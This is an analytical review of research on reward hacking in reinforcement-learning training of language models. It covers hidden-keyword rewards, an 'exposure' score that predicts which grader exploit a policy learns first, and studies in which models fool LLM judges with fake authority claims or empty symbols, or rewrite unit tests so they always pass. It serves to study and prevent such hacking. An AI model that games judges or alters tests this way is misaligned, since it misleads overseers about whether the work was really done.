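Many rewards are the sum of several parts, and the contrast between rollouts can come from any of them. For example, a reward might be nine-tenths an honest score and one-tenth a bonus for some irrelevant feature, which one rollout in a group of eight has. If the honest scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bonus adds about 0.5 to that rollout's advantage in GRPO. If all eight honest scores are equal, it adds about 2.6. In the second case, the advantage would be the same whether the bonus made up a thousandth of the reward or half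 of it, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is then proportional to the bonus.

### Experiments with a hidden keyword

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a set of experiments on a mixed reward of this kind. Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted training for AI models, gave a model writing tasks and planted a loophole by secretly rewarding a particular word:

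combined reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

The visible reward measures how well the text meets the stated requirements, the hidden reward depends on whether the word is present, and w is the weight of the hidden reward. The model never receives a description of the hidden reward. Because the word is unrelated to the task, checking for it with a simple program is enough to show whether the model has learned the exploit. Nearly all the runs used Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, and lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128, or about 12,800 rollouts per run.

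The experiment on rarity used one prompt, which asked only for a story about an ancient forest. Prime Intellect first rewarded several words together and found that those most closely associated with such forests spread fastest. It then picked six words, ranging from natural to out of place, and trained a separate model on each.

| Hidden word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% |
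|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect observes that above a starting rate of about 1 percent, each doubling of that rate reduces the number of steps by three to five. Between "midnight" and "ocean", each halving adds about 15 steps, which suggests that the relationship steepens below 1 percent, although Prime Intellect describes it as flattening there.

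The growth laws would lead us to expect a steeper rise at low rates. Scaled up from the 18 steps for "midnight", the log(1/p) law gives 25 steps for "copper" and 28 for "Tuesday", while the 1/p law gives 90 and 180. The measured times, 45 and somewhat over 100, fall between the two laws' predictions, though I would not put much weight on the fit.

The starting rates are very uncertain. All six equal a whole number out of 640, so the 0.16 percent rate is probably based on a single occurrence, and the rates for "copper" and "ocean" on two and three. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.004 to 0.87 percent.

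Rewarding one word also changed the rest of the story. With "Tuesday" as the hidden word, nine other words that Prime Intellect tracked shifted by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model seems to have moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories, where a day of the week fits more easily. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such shift, presumably because a forest story can easily include a copper key or copper-coloured leaves.

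### Visible tasks that are too easy or too hard

In the other experiments, the hidden word was "silver" and the prompts had explicit requirements. One prompt asked for a short text on the benefits of exercise in exactly five sentences of 8 to 15 words each, all in lower case and without commas, among other rules. Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same and varied only how the visible score was calculated.

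| Visible score | How it behaved in training | Steps until "silver" reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

"Silver" spread fastest where the visible score was out of reach or already perfect. In both cases, nearly all rollouts get the same visible score, so the hidden word is the main difference between them. The exploit took longer where the model could still improve at the visible task. Prime Intellect explains this as competition for a limited training signal, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation is one way such competition could arise. The gap between the extremes, 38 and 77 steps, is large enough to be convincing. The difference between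 47 and 51 could easily be chance, since Prime Intellect gives only one figure per condition.

Prime Intellect also added a rule that no word in the text could contain the letter "v". This rules out "silver", so it should have worked against the exploit, but the exploit spread more readily with the rule than without it. Prime Intellect attributes this to the rule capping the visible score, since so many English words contain a "v". Once that score stopped improving, the hidden word was the only remaining way to earn more.

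Averaging the score may be another reason. If the visible score is the average of ten checks, breaking one rule lowers it by a tenth, so using "silver" still raises the total reward whenever w is above about 9 percent. A text that already contains "seven" or "very" has failed the check anyway, so adding "silver" doesn't lower its score further. A rule that set the whole reward to zero whenever the hidden word appeared would have removed the incentive, but this one imposed only a small penalty.

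Instructions also had an unexpected effect. "Silver" took off at step 64 with no system message, at step 41 when the message prohibited writing about metals or metallic colours, and at step 51 when it permitted optimising for any scoring patterns. A three-billion-parameter model also learned the exploit sooner under the prohibition (step 53) than without a message (step 66), but with permission it didn't learn it within 100 steps. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely, even in a prohibition. In the growth laws, the prohibition would have raised the starting value of p. Two small models are weak evidence for this, and the permission result differs between them.

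Prime Intellect tracked how much the hidden reward varied within a group. The variance stayed near zero while "silver" was rare, rose steeply over roughly 20 steps, and peaked within two steps of the takeoff, when between 34 and 58 percent of texts contained the word. It then fell sharply as nearly every text came to include it. This is expected because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is p(1 − p), where p is the share of texts that earn it, and is largest when p is 50 percent. The peak is therefore no use as an early warning, because the exploit is already in about half of the rollouts by then.

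### Is any exploit too rare to learn?

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no safe rarity threshold" and that rarity only delays an exploit. Theory largely supports this if training is unlimited. Mei and colleagues prove that in one-step choice problems where no two actions have the same reward, the sampled policy gradient converges to the best action with probability one, however unlikely that action was at the start. Training of this kind can never bring into use an action whose probability is exactly zero, as Rad and colleagues point out, but a softmax policy gives every action a probability above zero.

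Real runs have a limited number of steps, though, and the experiments didn't test exploits rare enough for that limit to matter. The rarest word, "Tuesday", started at 0.16 percent, about 1,600 times more common than one in a million. At that rate, a batch of 128 contains the word about once every five steps. An exploit at one in a million would turn up about once every 7,800 steps, and a run of 100 steps would have a 1.3 percent chance of containing it at all. The conditions also favoured the exploit, since it took only one word and the prompt set no competing requirements.

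Lyu and colleagues report a counterexample from a control run, in which they trained a policy with no special preparation against a grader that accepts many kinds of worthless answer. The policy produced five such answers in 76,800 rollouts, a rate about 24 times lower than that of "Tuesday", and none of the exploits took off. Rarity was enough to protect that policy in a run of that length. In their other runs, they deliberately raised the starting rates and found a link between the expected number of hits per step and the time of takeoff.

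In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI describes another obstacle. It built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to get models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning. It suspects that the Qwen 3 models it trained tend not to carry the habit of cheating from one problem to another.

If that is right, adding up the hits across a whole run overstates the danger for such models. The forest experiment used the same prompt throughout, so every hit raised the chance of the next one. A typical run spreads its rollouts over many prompts. Lyu and colleagues used 2,229 training problems, or about 34 rollouts per problem in a run of 76,800. If the policy had to discover an exploit separately on each problem, it would need to hit the exploit in about 1 in 34 rollouts (3 percent) on a given problem to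 be expected to find it there once.

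## Predicting which exploit a policy finds first, and when

A grader usually has several flaws, and a developer may have time to fix only some of them before training. Much of the evidence about which flaw a policy will exploit first comes from mathematics tasks graded by a judge, a second language model that compares the policy's answer with the correct one. Developers use judges because simple matching rules reject many correct answers written in an unexpected form.

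*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares two such judges. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, and the other was the same model after extra training in grading, which made it more accurate on ordinary answers. When given empty symbols such as a lone "{" as the answer, the original judge accepted 23.6 percent of them and the trained judge 29.5 percent. Each judge then helped supply the reward for a seven-billion-parameter policy by reviewing the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Although both judges could be fooled, the policy exploited only the trained one. After about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward rose sharply while its answers got worse. Most of the exploits were single symbols or long stretches of gibberish.

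The paper suggests the policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since writing a single brace takes no skill. Lyu and colleagues instead look at how often the policy happens to write the strings that a judge accepts.

### The exposure score

Their score for each exploit is its exposure:

exposure = rollouts per step × propensity × false-positive rate

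This is the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step if the policy doesn't change. Before training, a developer can measure how often the policy produces the exploit by sampling the starting policy, and how often the judge rewards it by giving the judge examples to grade.

In one of the study's runs, the policy generated 256 rollouts per step and could produce two exploits. In the first, a claim of authority, the policy told the judge that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. In the second, an empty explanation, it said the answer was correct and promised a proof but gave none.

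| Exploit | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| Empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |

The claim of authority would be expected to earn 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33 rewards per step, more than twice as many as the empty explanation, because the policy wrote it much more often. A developer who tested only the judge would have worried more about the empty explanation, which fooled the judge nine times out of ten. In training, the policy's use of the claim of authority rose sharply at step 60, but its use of the empty explanation never did.

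### Planting the exploits

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with whole-number answers. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, 13 taken from *From Accuracy to Robustness*. These answers include lone symbols, random characters, bare claims of correctness, instructions addressed to the judge, and openers such as "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

The model almost never produces the 14 patterns unprompted. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of them, so their combined exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every one. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples. The researchers made three starting policies and rotated these percentages so that every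 pattern had each one once. Otherwise, propensity and false-positive rate might have been correlated, for example because judges tend to accept the formats that policies tend to produce.

Of the 36 main runs, 24 cover every combination of four judges, easy or hard problems, and the three starting policies. Another nine test three further judges on hard problems, and the last three are controls with nothing planted. Every ten steps of each 300-step run, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. For each exploit, the researchers measured the share of outputs that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge. The exploit's onset was the first evaluation at which this share was at least five percentage points above its starting value and remained so at the next evaluation. The researchers recorded every exposure score before training began.

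### Which exploit came first

Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take off was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of propensity and false-positive rate. That exploit had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two, and in five it ranked first on neither.

Exposure has a smaller lead in predicting whether an exploit takes off at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploit that took off above a randomly chosen one that did not 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the false-positive rate and 84.7 percent for propensity. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did so only 37.9 percent of the time, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

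The 12 successes are not independent tests, because the runs began from only three starting policies. Planted patterns also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than would be expected by accident. Lyu and colleagues address both objections with six more runs, including the one in the table above. Each had its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. In every pair, the policy used one pattern more often while the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure predicted the right exploit in all six runs. The false-positive rate would have been wrong in four of them, and propensity would have been wrong in the other two.

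The same reasoning explains the puzzle of the two judges. Lyu and colleagues tested both judges with the exact strings they had planted. The trained judge accepted a lone "{" on 63 percent of problems and "Thought process:" on 61 percent, while the original accepted them on 13 and 37 percent. Policies exploited the trained judge from all three starting points on hard problems, but exploited the original from only the one that gave any exploit a high exposure. The averages of 23.6 and 29.5 percent hid this difference because they covered many kinds of symbol. For some patterns, a single string's false-positive rate differed from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points, so an audit has to use the strings the policy writes.

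### How long it took

Exploits with higher exposure also took off sooner. The line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the 12 first onsets amounts to roughly

onset step ≈ 280 ÷ exposure

so doubling the exposure halves the wait. This matches the growth law for GRPO when hits are much rarer than one per group. It also fits the idea that an exploit takes off after earning a certain number of rewards. The exploits that took off in the main runs had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset, which is a wide range for a supposedly fixed number. The rate of collection rises as training reinforces the exploit, and the 12 winners averaged 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting exposure.

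The formula predicted that the claim of authority would appear at about step 82, with a 90 percent prediction window from step 44 to step 153. It appeared at step 60. In all six runs with two planted patterns, the first onset fell inside the predicted window but came early, at 62 to 73 percent of the predicted step. The formula seems good enough to separate a risk at step 50 from one at step 200, but not to make much finer distinctions.

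No exploit in the main runs took off from an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step. Of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns, 13 had at least one exploit at or above that level. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of those 13 runs and in none of the other eight.

The value of 1.92 may not apply to other setups. It comes from one model, one learning rate and runs of 300 steps, and a longer run would give slower exploits more time. Run length may not be the whole explanation, though, because the formula puts an exposure of 1.92 at about step 144, less than halfway through. Lyu and colleagues also found that planted patterns fade from the policy's output unless the judge accepts them, so an exploit that earns rewards too slowly might disappear before it has collected enough.

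### Why exploits took off only on hard problems

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, showed no exploitation, even when an exploit's exposure was as high as 9.4.

This is partly because GRPO gives a success a larger advantage when fewer of the other answers in its group succeed. In the first ten steps, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19 to 23 percent of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

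That difference, a factor of about 2.6, cannot explain everything. Dividing the exposure of 9.4 by 2.6 still leaves 3.6, comfortably above the level at which exploits took off on hard problems. The exploits that the judge rejects matter too, because each rejection makes the policy less likely to try again. If the judge accepts an exploit at rate f, and accepts a share q of all the answers in the group, the exploit's average advantage over acceptances and rejections is approximately

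(f − q) ÷ √[q(1 − q)]

An exploit's average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts the exploit more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. If the judge accepts a lone "{" 63 percent of the time and accepts 21 percent of all answers, as on hard problems, the brace's average advantage is about 1.0. If it accepts 64 percent of all answers, as on easy problems, the brace's average advantage is slightly below zero. The policy would then do just as well by trying to solve the problem, so training would not favor the brace.

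Lyu and colleagues tested a second score that multiplies this average advantage by propensity. It predicted the same 12 winners as exposure and was better at predicting which exploits would take off (99.3 percent, compared with 97.4 percent for exposure), mainly because it was low for exploits that failed on easy problems. This score was not part of their main test, so it should be tested on new runs. It requires only one extra measurement, the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts.

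The gap between hard and easy problems comes mainly from GRPO's subtraction of the group average, and its division by the standard deviation contributes little. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the division gives extra weight both to problems that the policy nearly always fails and to those that it nearly always solves. The weight is 1/√[p(1 − p)], where p is the success rate, so a problem with a 10 percent success rate gets the same weight as one with 90 percent. By Lyu and colleagues' calculation, an accepted exploit would still have an advantage of 0.77 to 0.81 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones under Dr. GRPO, a variant that keeps the subtraction and drops the division.

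These results are consistent with the keyword experiments, where the hidden word spread quickly even when the visible task was already perfect. The hidden word earned a bonus on top of full marks, whereas the exploit in the mathematics runs replaces the answer and can't earn more than a correct one.

### Blocking one exploit, and what replaces it

If a developer blocks the exploit with the highest exposure, the policy may move to the next. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and recorded beforehand which exploit they predicted the policy would find first in each.

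Two runs blocked the pattern that fooled the judge most often. The same exploit became dominant as before, so fixing the judge's worst flaw had not helped. The other two runs blocked the exploit that had originally become dominant. Another exploit then began to spread rapidly, only 10 or 20 steps later than the first one had. In one of these two runs, the new dominant exploit was the one ranked second by exposure, as predicted.

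Of the four predictions, only the one for the other run failed. A fake system notice ranked first by exposure, but the judge accepted it only 30 percent of the time, and the judge was already accepting 26 percent of the policy's answers. The notice therefore had almost no average advantage and never spread. The exploit that ranked third by exposure spread instead.

Exposure also does little to predict what happens after the first onset. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. Its exposure before training was 0.89 to 1.46 in these runs, whereas no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs.

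The average-advantage formula explains how an exploit that starts out weak can eventually win. In one of these runs, the claim of authority began to spread quickly at step 50 and the empty explanation at step 70. Once nearly every answer is a claim of authority, the judge accepts about 61 percent of the group, and the claim no longer has an advantage. The empty explanation, which the judge accepts 90 percent of the time, then has an average advantage of about 0.6. The exploit that collects rewards fastest leads early in training, and the one that fools the judge most reliably leads later, provided the policy still produces it.

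That condition matters. In the run from the first table, which used the same judge and the same two patterns, the empty explanation had vanished from the policy's output by the time the claim of authority dominated, and it never took over. A developer who wants to know where a long run will end up therefore has reason to fix the high false-positive rates as well as the high exposures.

### Predicting onset for a whole training recipe

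Lyu and colleagues kept the training settings almost constant, but a developer planning a run can change the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of rollouts. The developer may want to know which choice will delay hacking the longest. Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to answer that question.

The initial dataset covers 325 training runs, with more than 19.3 million rollouts, in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. Most runs had a loophole in the tests. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, and the grader accepted a model's own version of that function. In 20 runs, the grader instead gave full reward to any program that passed the few examples printed in the problem, so a model could hard-code the answers to those examples. Onset here means the first step at which at least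 half of the rollouts are hacks.

SimHack does not contain a language model. For each problem it stores three probabilities: that the next rollout will be correct, a hack, or something else, usually an ordinary failure. It then alternates between two operations. It draws random outcomes for the problems scheduled in the current step, and it updates the probabilities for all the problems in response. Leaving aside a smoothing term, the update is

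new Δ = Δ + η × (A × Δ + b)

Here Δ is how far training has shifted the log-odds of a correct answer or a hack on a given problem, relative to the "something else" category, and η is the learning rate. The simulator calculates A and b from the sampled outcomes, each weighted by its advantage within its group, as in GRPO. A strengthens or weakens existing shifts, and b adds new ones.

Both terms can carry an effect from one problem to another. For each problem, the simulator learns how strongly a correct answer or a hack affects the other problems, and how strongly the problem responds to what happens on them. Hacks evidently spread between problems in these runs, whereas EleutherAI suspected that they failed to do so in its own Qwen 3 models. The environments may explain the difference. EleutherAI used 26 types of exploit, but every problem in a SimHack run had the same loophole, so a hack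 learned on one would work on all of them.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onset for the larger one under eight recipes not used in the fitting. For each recipe, they compared the median onset of 100 simulated runs with that of real runs. The average error was 11.3 percent. Predicting from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5 percent, because onset varies so much between runs.

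One of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate, makes both errors look slightly smaller than they should. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on it, presumably because no run reached 50 percent hacking and the researchers counted the last step as the onset in such cases. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent, and the simulator's is still the lower of the two.

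The method takes a lot of preparation. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. To estimate the starting probabilities, Deng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 problems, about 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model produces. The preparation is worthwhile for comparing dozens of recipes, but not for a single run. A developer must also know the exploit beforehand, be able to detect it, and have reference runs in which it spreads.

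### Problem order and rollout count

Many developers train on easy problems first, but in these experiments that order led to hacking earlier than many alternatives did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because it leaves the difficult problems for late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete little with hacks. The mathematics runs, in which exploits became common only on hard problems, support this explanation.

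The researchers used the simulator to choose four hand-designed orders, then tested them in real training. Onset came 96.6 percent later on average than under four comparison orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. The comparison orders include the easy-first order and one that put the most hackable problems first, so the figure does not measure the gain over a random order.

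Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 can also bring onset forward, as expected, since exposure is proportional to the number of rollouts per step. However, a step with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as many rollouts as one with 16, so onset may come after fewer steps without coming after fewer total rollouts. Total rollouts are usually closer to what a developer pays for.

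### Does the starting rate matter?

Deng and colleagues also report that the initial hacking rate does not determine onset. A policy that hacked more often before training took considerably longer to reach a 50 percent hacking rate than one that rarely hacked. This appears to contradict the finding that onset is inversely proportional to exposure.

Lyu and colleagues rank exploits that compete within one run. The model, problems, learning rate and honest alternatives are the same for every exploit, so the ranking depends mainly on the rate at which each one earns rewards. Deng and colleagues compare runs in which those factors differ. The mathematics experiments would have given the same answer as Deng and colleagues if the researchers had compared across problem sets, because an exploit with an exposure of 9.4 on easy problems never took off, while one with an exposure of 1.92 on hard problems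 did.

The initial hacking rate is also a cruder measure than exposure. In the runs with the run_tests() loophole, it includes attempts that earned no reward for the hack. It also combines behaviours that training affects differently. In the runs with visible examples, many programs passed the examples but had errors that the examples didn't catch. Outright hard-coding was much rarer at the start, but it became dominant during training.

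A developer is therefore better off using exposure to decide which loophole to fix first, and a simulator or trial runs to predict when hacking will begin under a new training recipe. The value 280 in the timing formula comes from one study's training settings, and there is no reason to expect it to hold elsewhere.

Once training has begun, measurements from the run can improve the forecast. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a probe-based score for coding models that rises before hacking becomes frequent. On average, the score crossed its warning level near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained 25 percent of rollouts. That leaves enough time to stop a run, though the compute for the earlier steps has already been used.

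### Exploits that accompany good answers

A policy that submits a lone brace makes no attempt to solve the problem, but a response to an open-ended writing task can be good and also contain something the judge rewards for no good reason. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed for this case, called CHERRL, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scores the response against a list of criteria, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response shows a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a blessing-like tone, praise for the response itself, and a rigid format.

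The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction following and on medical questions. They defined onset as the point when the bonus had clearly raised the total reward above the first judge's score and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses. The policy learned to collect the bonus in six of the eight task-feature combinations.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
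|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the feature in good responses with the odds of finding it in poor ones. A value below 1 means the feature is less common in good responses. Within each task, onset came earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task itself makes features that tend to appear in good responses more common, before the policy has learned anything about the bonus. Lyu and colleagues' definition of exposure leaves out this effect. It didn't matter for their exploits, because a response that matched one of their patterns contained no real attempt at the problem.

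Six runs is a small sample. The researchers measured the odds ratio over the first 60 steps of training, and the earliest onset came at step 68, so the ratio is not quite a prediction. It also doesn't measure how common a feature is, so a rare feature can have the same ratio as a common one.

A larger bonus made onset earlier, but by less than one might expect. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for rewarded words in medical answers from step 133 to step 70, and the onset for the rigid format in instruction following from step 316 to step 262. The format was hard for this model to produce. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. Once the format had begun to spread, its share of top-scoring responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, whatever the size of the bonus.

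Results from CATCH, a similar testbed for programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, are consistent with those from the mathematics runs. According to Lyu and colleagues, they show that a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking emerges.

### Runs with nothing planted

In the two remaining CHERRL combinations, the policy never learned to collect the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect the policy didn't find the rewarded features in time because a blessing-like tone is too rare in instruction following and a rigid format is too rare in medical answers. They did not test this with longer runs.

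The controls of Lyu and colleagues are a cleaner test of rarity. Three runs used the judge that was easiest to fool, hard problems and a policy with no planted patterns, and no exploit took off. An exploit took off in all three matching runs with planted patterns. The unplanted run described earlier, in which no exploit took off either, used the trained judge from the original puzzle.

Under these results, as under the theory discussed earlier, Prime Intellect's claim that no rarity is safe holds only for unlimited training. The timing formula can roughly estimate how long onset might take. Suppose all 19 natural matches in 174,760 responses had been the same exploit and the judge always accepted it. Its exposure would have been about 0.028, and the formula would put its onset near step 11,000. With twice as many rollouts per step, as in the DeepSeek run of 10,400 steps, the estimate falls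 to about 5,500. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the exposures the formula is based on and ignore the possibility that the exploit fades first.

Other policies found exploits without being taught them. The seven-billion-parameter policy in *From Accuracy to Robustness* found one after about 450 iterations, using the same trained judge that the smaller policy had not exploited in 300 steps. The two runs differ in too many ways to show whether size, time or something else explains the different results. Deng and colleagues also put loopholes in the environment without teaching their models to use them. EleutherAI's models, however, learned exploits slowly unless the prompt told them to look for some.

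The main weakness of the exposure study is therefore that Lyu and colleagues knew all 14 patterns in advance and planted them in a single small model. A stronger policy might begin with an exploit that is not on the list, and the audit would then leave out exposure to that exploit altogether. Planting is not unrealistic in itself. Lyu and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning data with about 1 percent hacking examples is enough to make the behaviour resurface in reinforcement learning, and that is not far from the share in their smaller doses.

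## Why one model finds a loophole that another misses

Lyu and colleagues planted exploits in their model's fine-tuning data to set how likely it was to try each one at the start. In ordinary training, that likelihood depends on what the model learned before it entered the environment, so two models can begin the same run with very different chances of trying the same exploit.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models the same multi-step tasks, such as searching server logs, with instructions that didn't mention cheating. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example responses and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The cause of the gap must lie somewhere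 after pretraining, but the comparison doesn't prove that it was reinforcement learning, because the two training processes differ in other ways too.

If a developer trained both models on these tasks, with 256 rollouts per step and a grader that accepted every exploit, V3 would start with about 1.5 rewarded exploits per step and R1-Zero with about 36.

### Eight models and one small environment

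In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models in an environment simple enough to measure hacking exactly. The task comes from the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player combines a few given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives two Python files. One has the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other has the test that checks the answer. The model returns its own version of both.

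The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned answer. The true reward is 1 if the answer reaches the original target with the original numbers. A rollout is a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true reward. The model can cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the problem into one it can solve.

The eight models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each trained with GRPO for five passes through 4,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem in each pass, or up to 160,000 rollouts in total. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the arithmetic instead.

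Model size doesn't explain which models hacked the reward, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't and a model less than half as large did. Both models that hacked it started when the true reward stopped improving. This resembles Prime Intellect's finding that a hidden keyword spreads faster once a model can't improve at the visible task, but the timing doesn't explain why only these two models found the loophole.

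### What 1.2 percent of the examples changed

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues did this with solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which sometimes cheated without being asked to when it couldn't find an answer. They followed the common practice of keeping only the solutions that earned the proxy reward, which removes honest failures but keeps every successful hack. Of the 15,599 solutions left, about 1.2 percent, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

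The table shows what happened when models that had stayed honest went through this fine-tuning and then the same reinforcement learning.

| Model | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 96% in the final evaluation |
| Qwen3-8B | 80–90% at its peak in training |
| Qwen3-4B | under 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | under 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | near zero |

Just after fine-tuning, all the models still hacked at a rate close to zero, so a quick check at that point would have found little to worry about. But hacking in the Qwen models rose sharply during reinforcement learning.

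A control run shows that the hacks in the data caused the model to hack, at least for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Khalifa and colleagues removed those hacks and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero, and the model ended up solving about 78 percent of the problems honestly. No other version of the training they tried on this model did better.

The exposure formula makes the speed of the change less surprising. If a step consists of 32 problems with eight rollouts each, a model that copied the hacks at the rate in its training data would produce about three per step. A rewritten test always passes, so all three would earn the reward. An exposure of three is above the lowest at which an exploit took off in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, and their timing formula would predict onset near step 90. The models that learned to hack in *Countdown-Code* began doing so within about 100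 steps. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two studies used different models, tasks and definitions of onset.

Llama 3.1 8B's behavior is harder to explain because it saw the same examples and trained with the same settings as the two larger Qwen models. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in its earlier training may be responsible. It may have copied fewer of the hacks, or the hacks it copied may have earned too little reward over its other answers to become more common.

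Llama models are not immune to reward hacking in general. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* trained base models (pretrained only) of 7 to 8 billion parameters on programming problems with three loopholes in the test program. The Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and OLMo models all ended with hacking rates between 45 and 50 percent. Choosing Llama because of its record in *Countdown-Code* would not have reduced hacking here.

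### The number of hacks or their share?

The more resistant models may have seen too few hacks. Khalifa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three small models on 2,000 examples each, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. All three models started hacking earlier when more of the examples were hacks. Llama 3.2 3B reached a hacking rate of about 80 percent in every case. When 5 percent of the examples were hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 percent. Both reached 45 to 52 percent when 10 or 20 percent of the examples were hacks.

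Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks in the data is what matters, rather than their number. They contrast this with research on data poisoning, in which a fixed number of bad examples was enough however large the dataset was. But their test alone can't separate the two explanations, because with the total fixed at 2,000, raising the share from 5 to 20 percent also raises the number of hacks from 100 to 400.

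Comparing the two experiments gives better evidence for their conclusion. In the first, Llama 3.2 3B's data contained nearly 200 hacks among 15,599 examples, and the model ended with a hacking rate below 20 percent. In the second, the data contained 100 hacks among 2,000 examples, and the rate reached about 80 percent. Fewer hacks had a larger effect when they made up a larger share of the data. The first experiment also included far more honest solutions, which may have made hacking less necessary.

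Honest examples may also have made Qwen2.5-3B less likely to hack. When the instruction-tuned version was trained without first being fine-tuned on examples, it ended up hacking on about 60 percent of problems. If the fixed-size test used the same version, as seems likely, the model hacked much less after fine-tuning on 1,900 honest solutions and 100 hacks than it did with no examples.

### Two models, two different exploits

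Two models that learn to hack may use different loopholes. Khalifa and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned by reinforcement learning alone. The larger model rewrote the test in virtually all of its hacks. The smaller model never changed the test. It changed the target in every hack, and in about 7 percent of them it also changed the given numbers.

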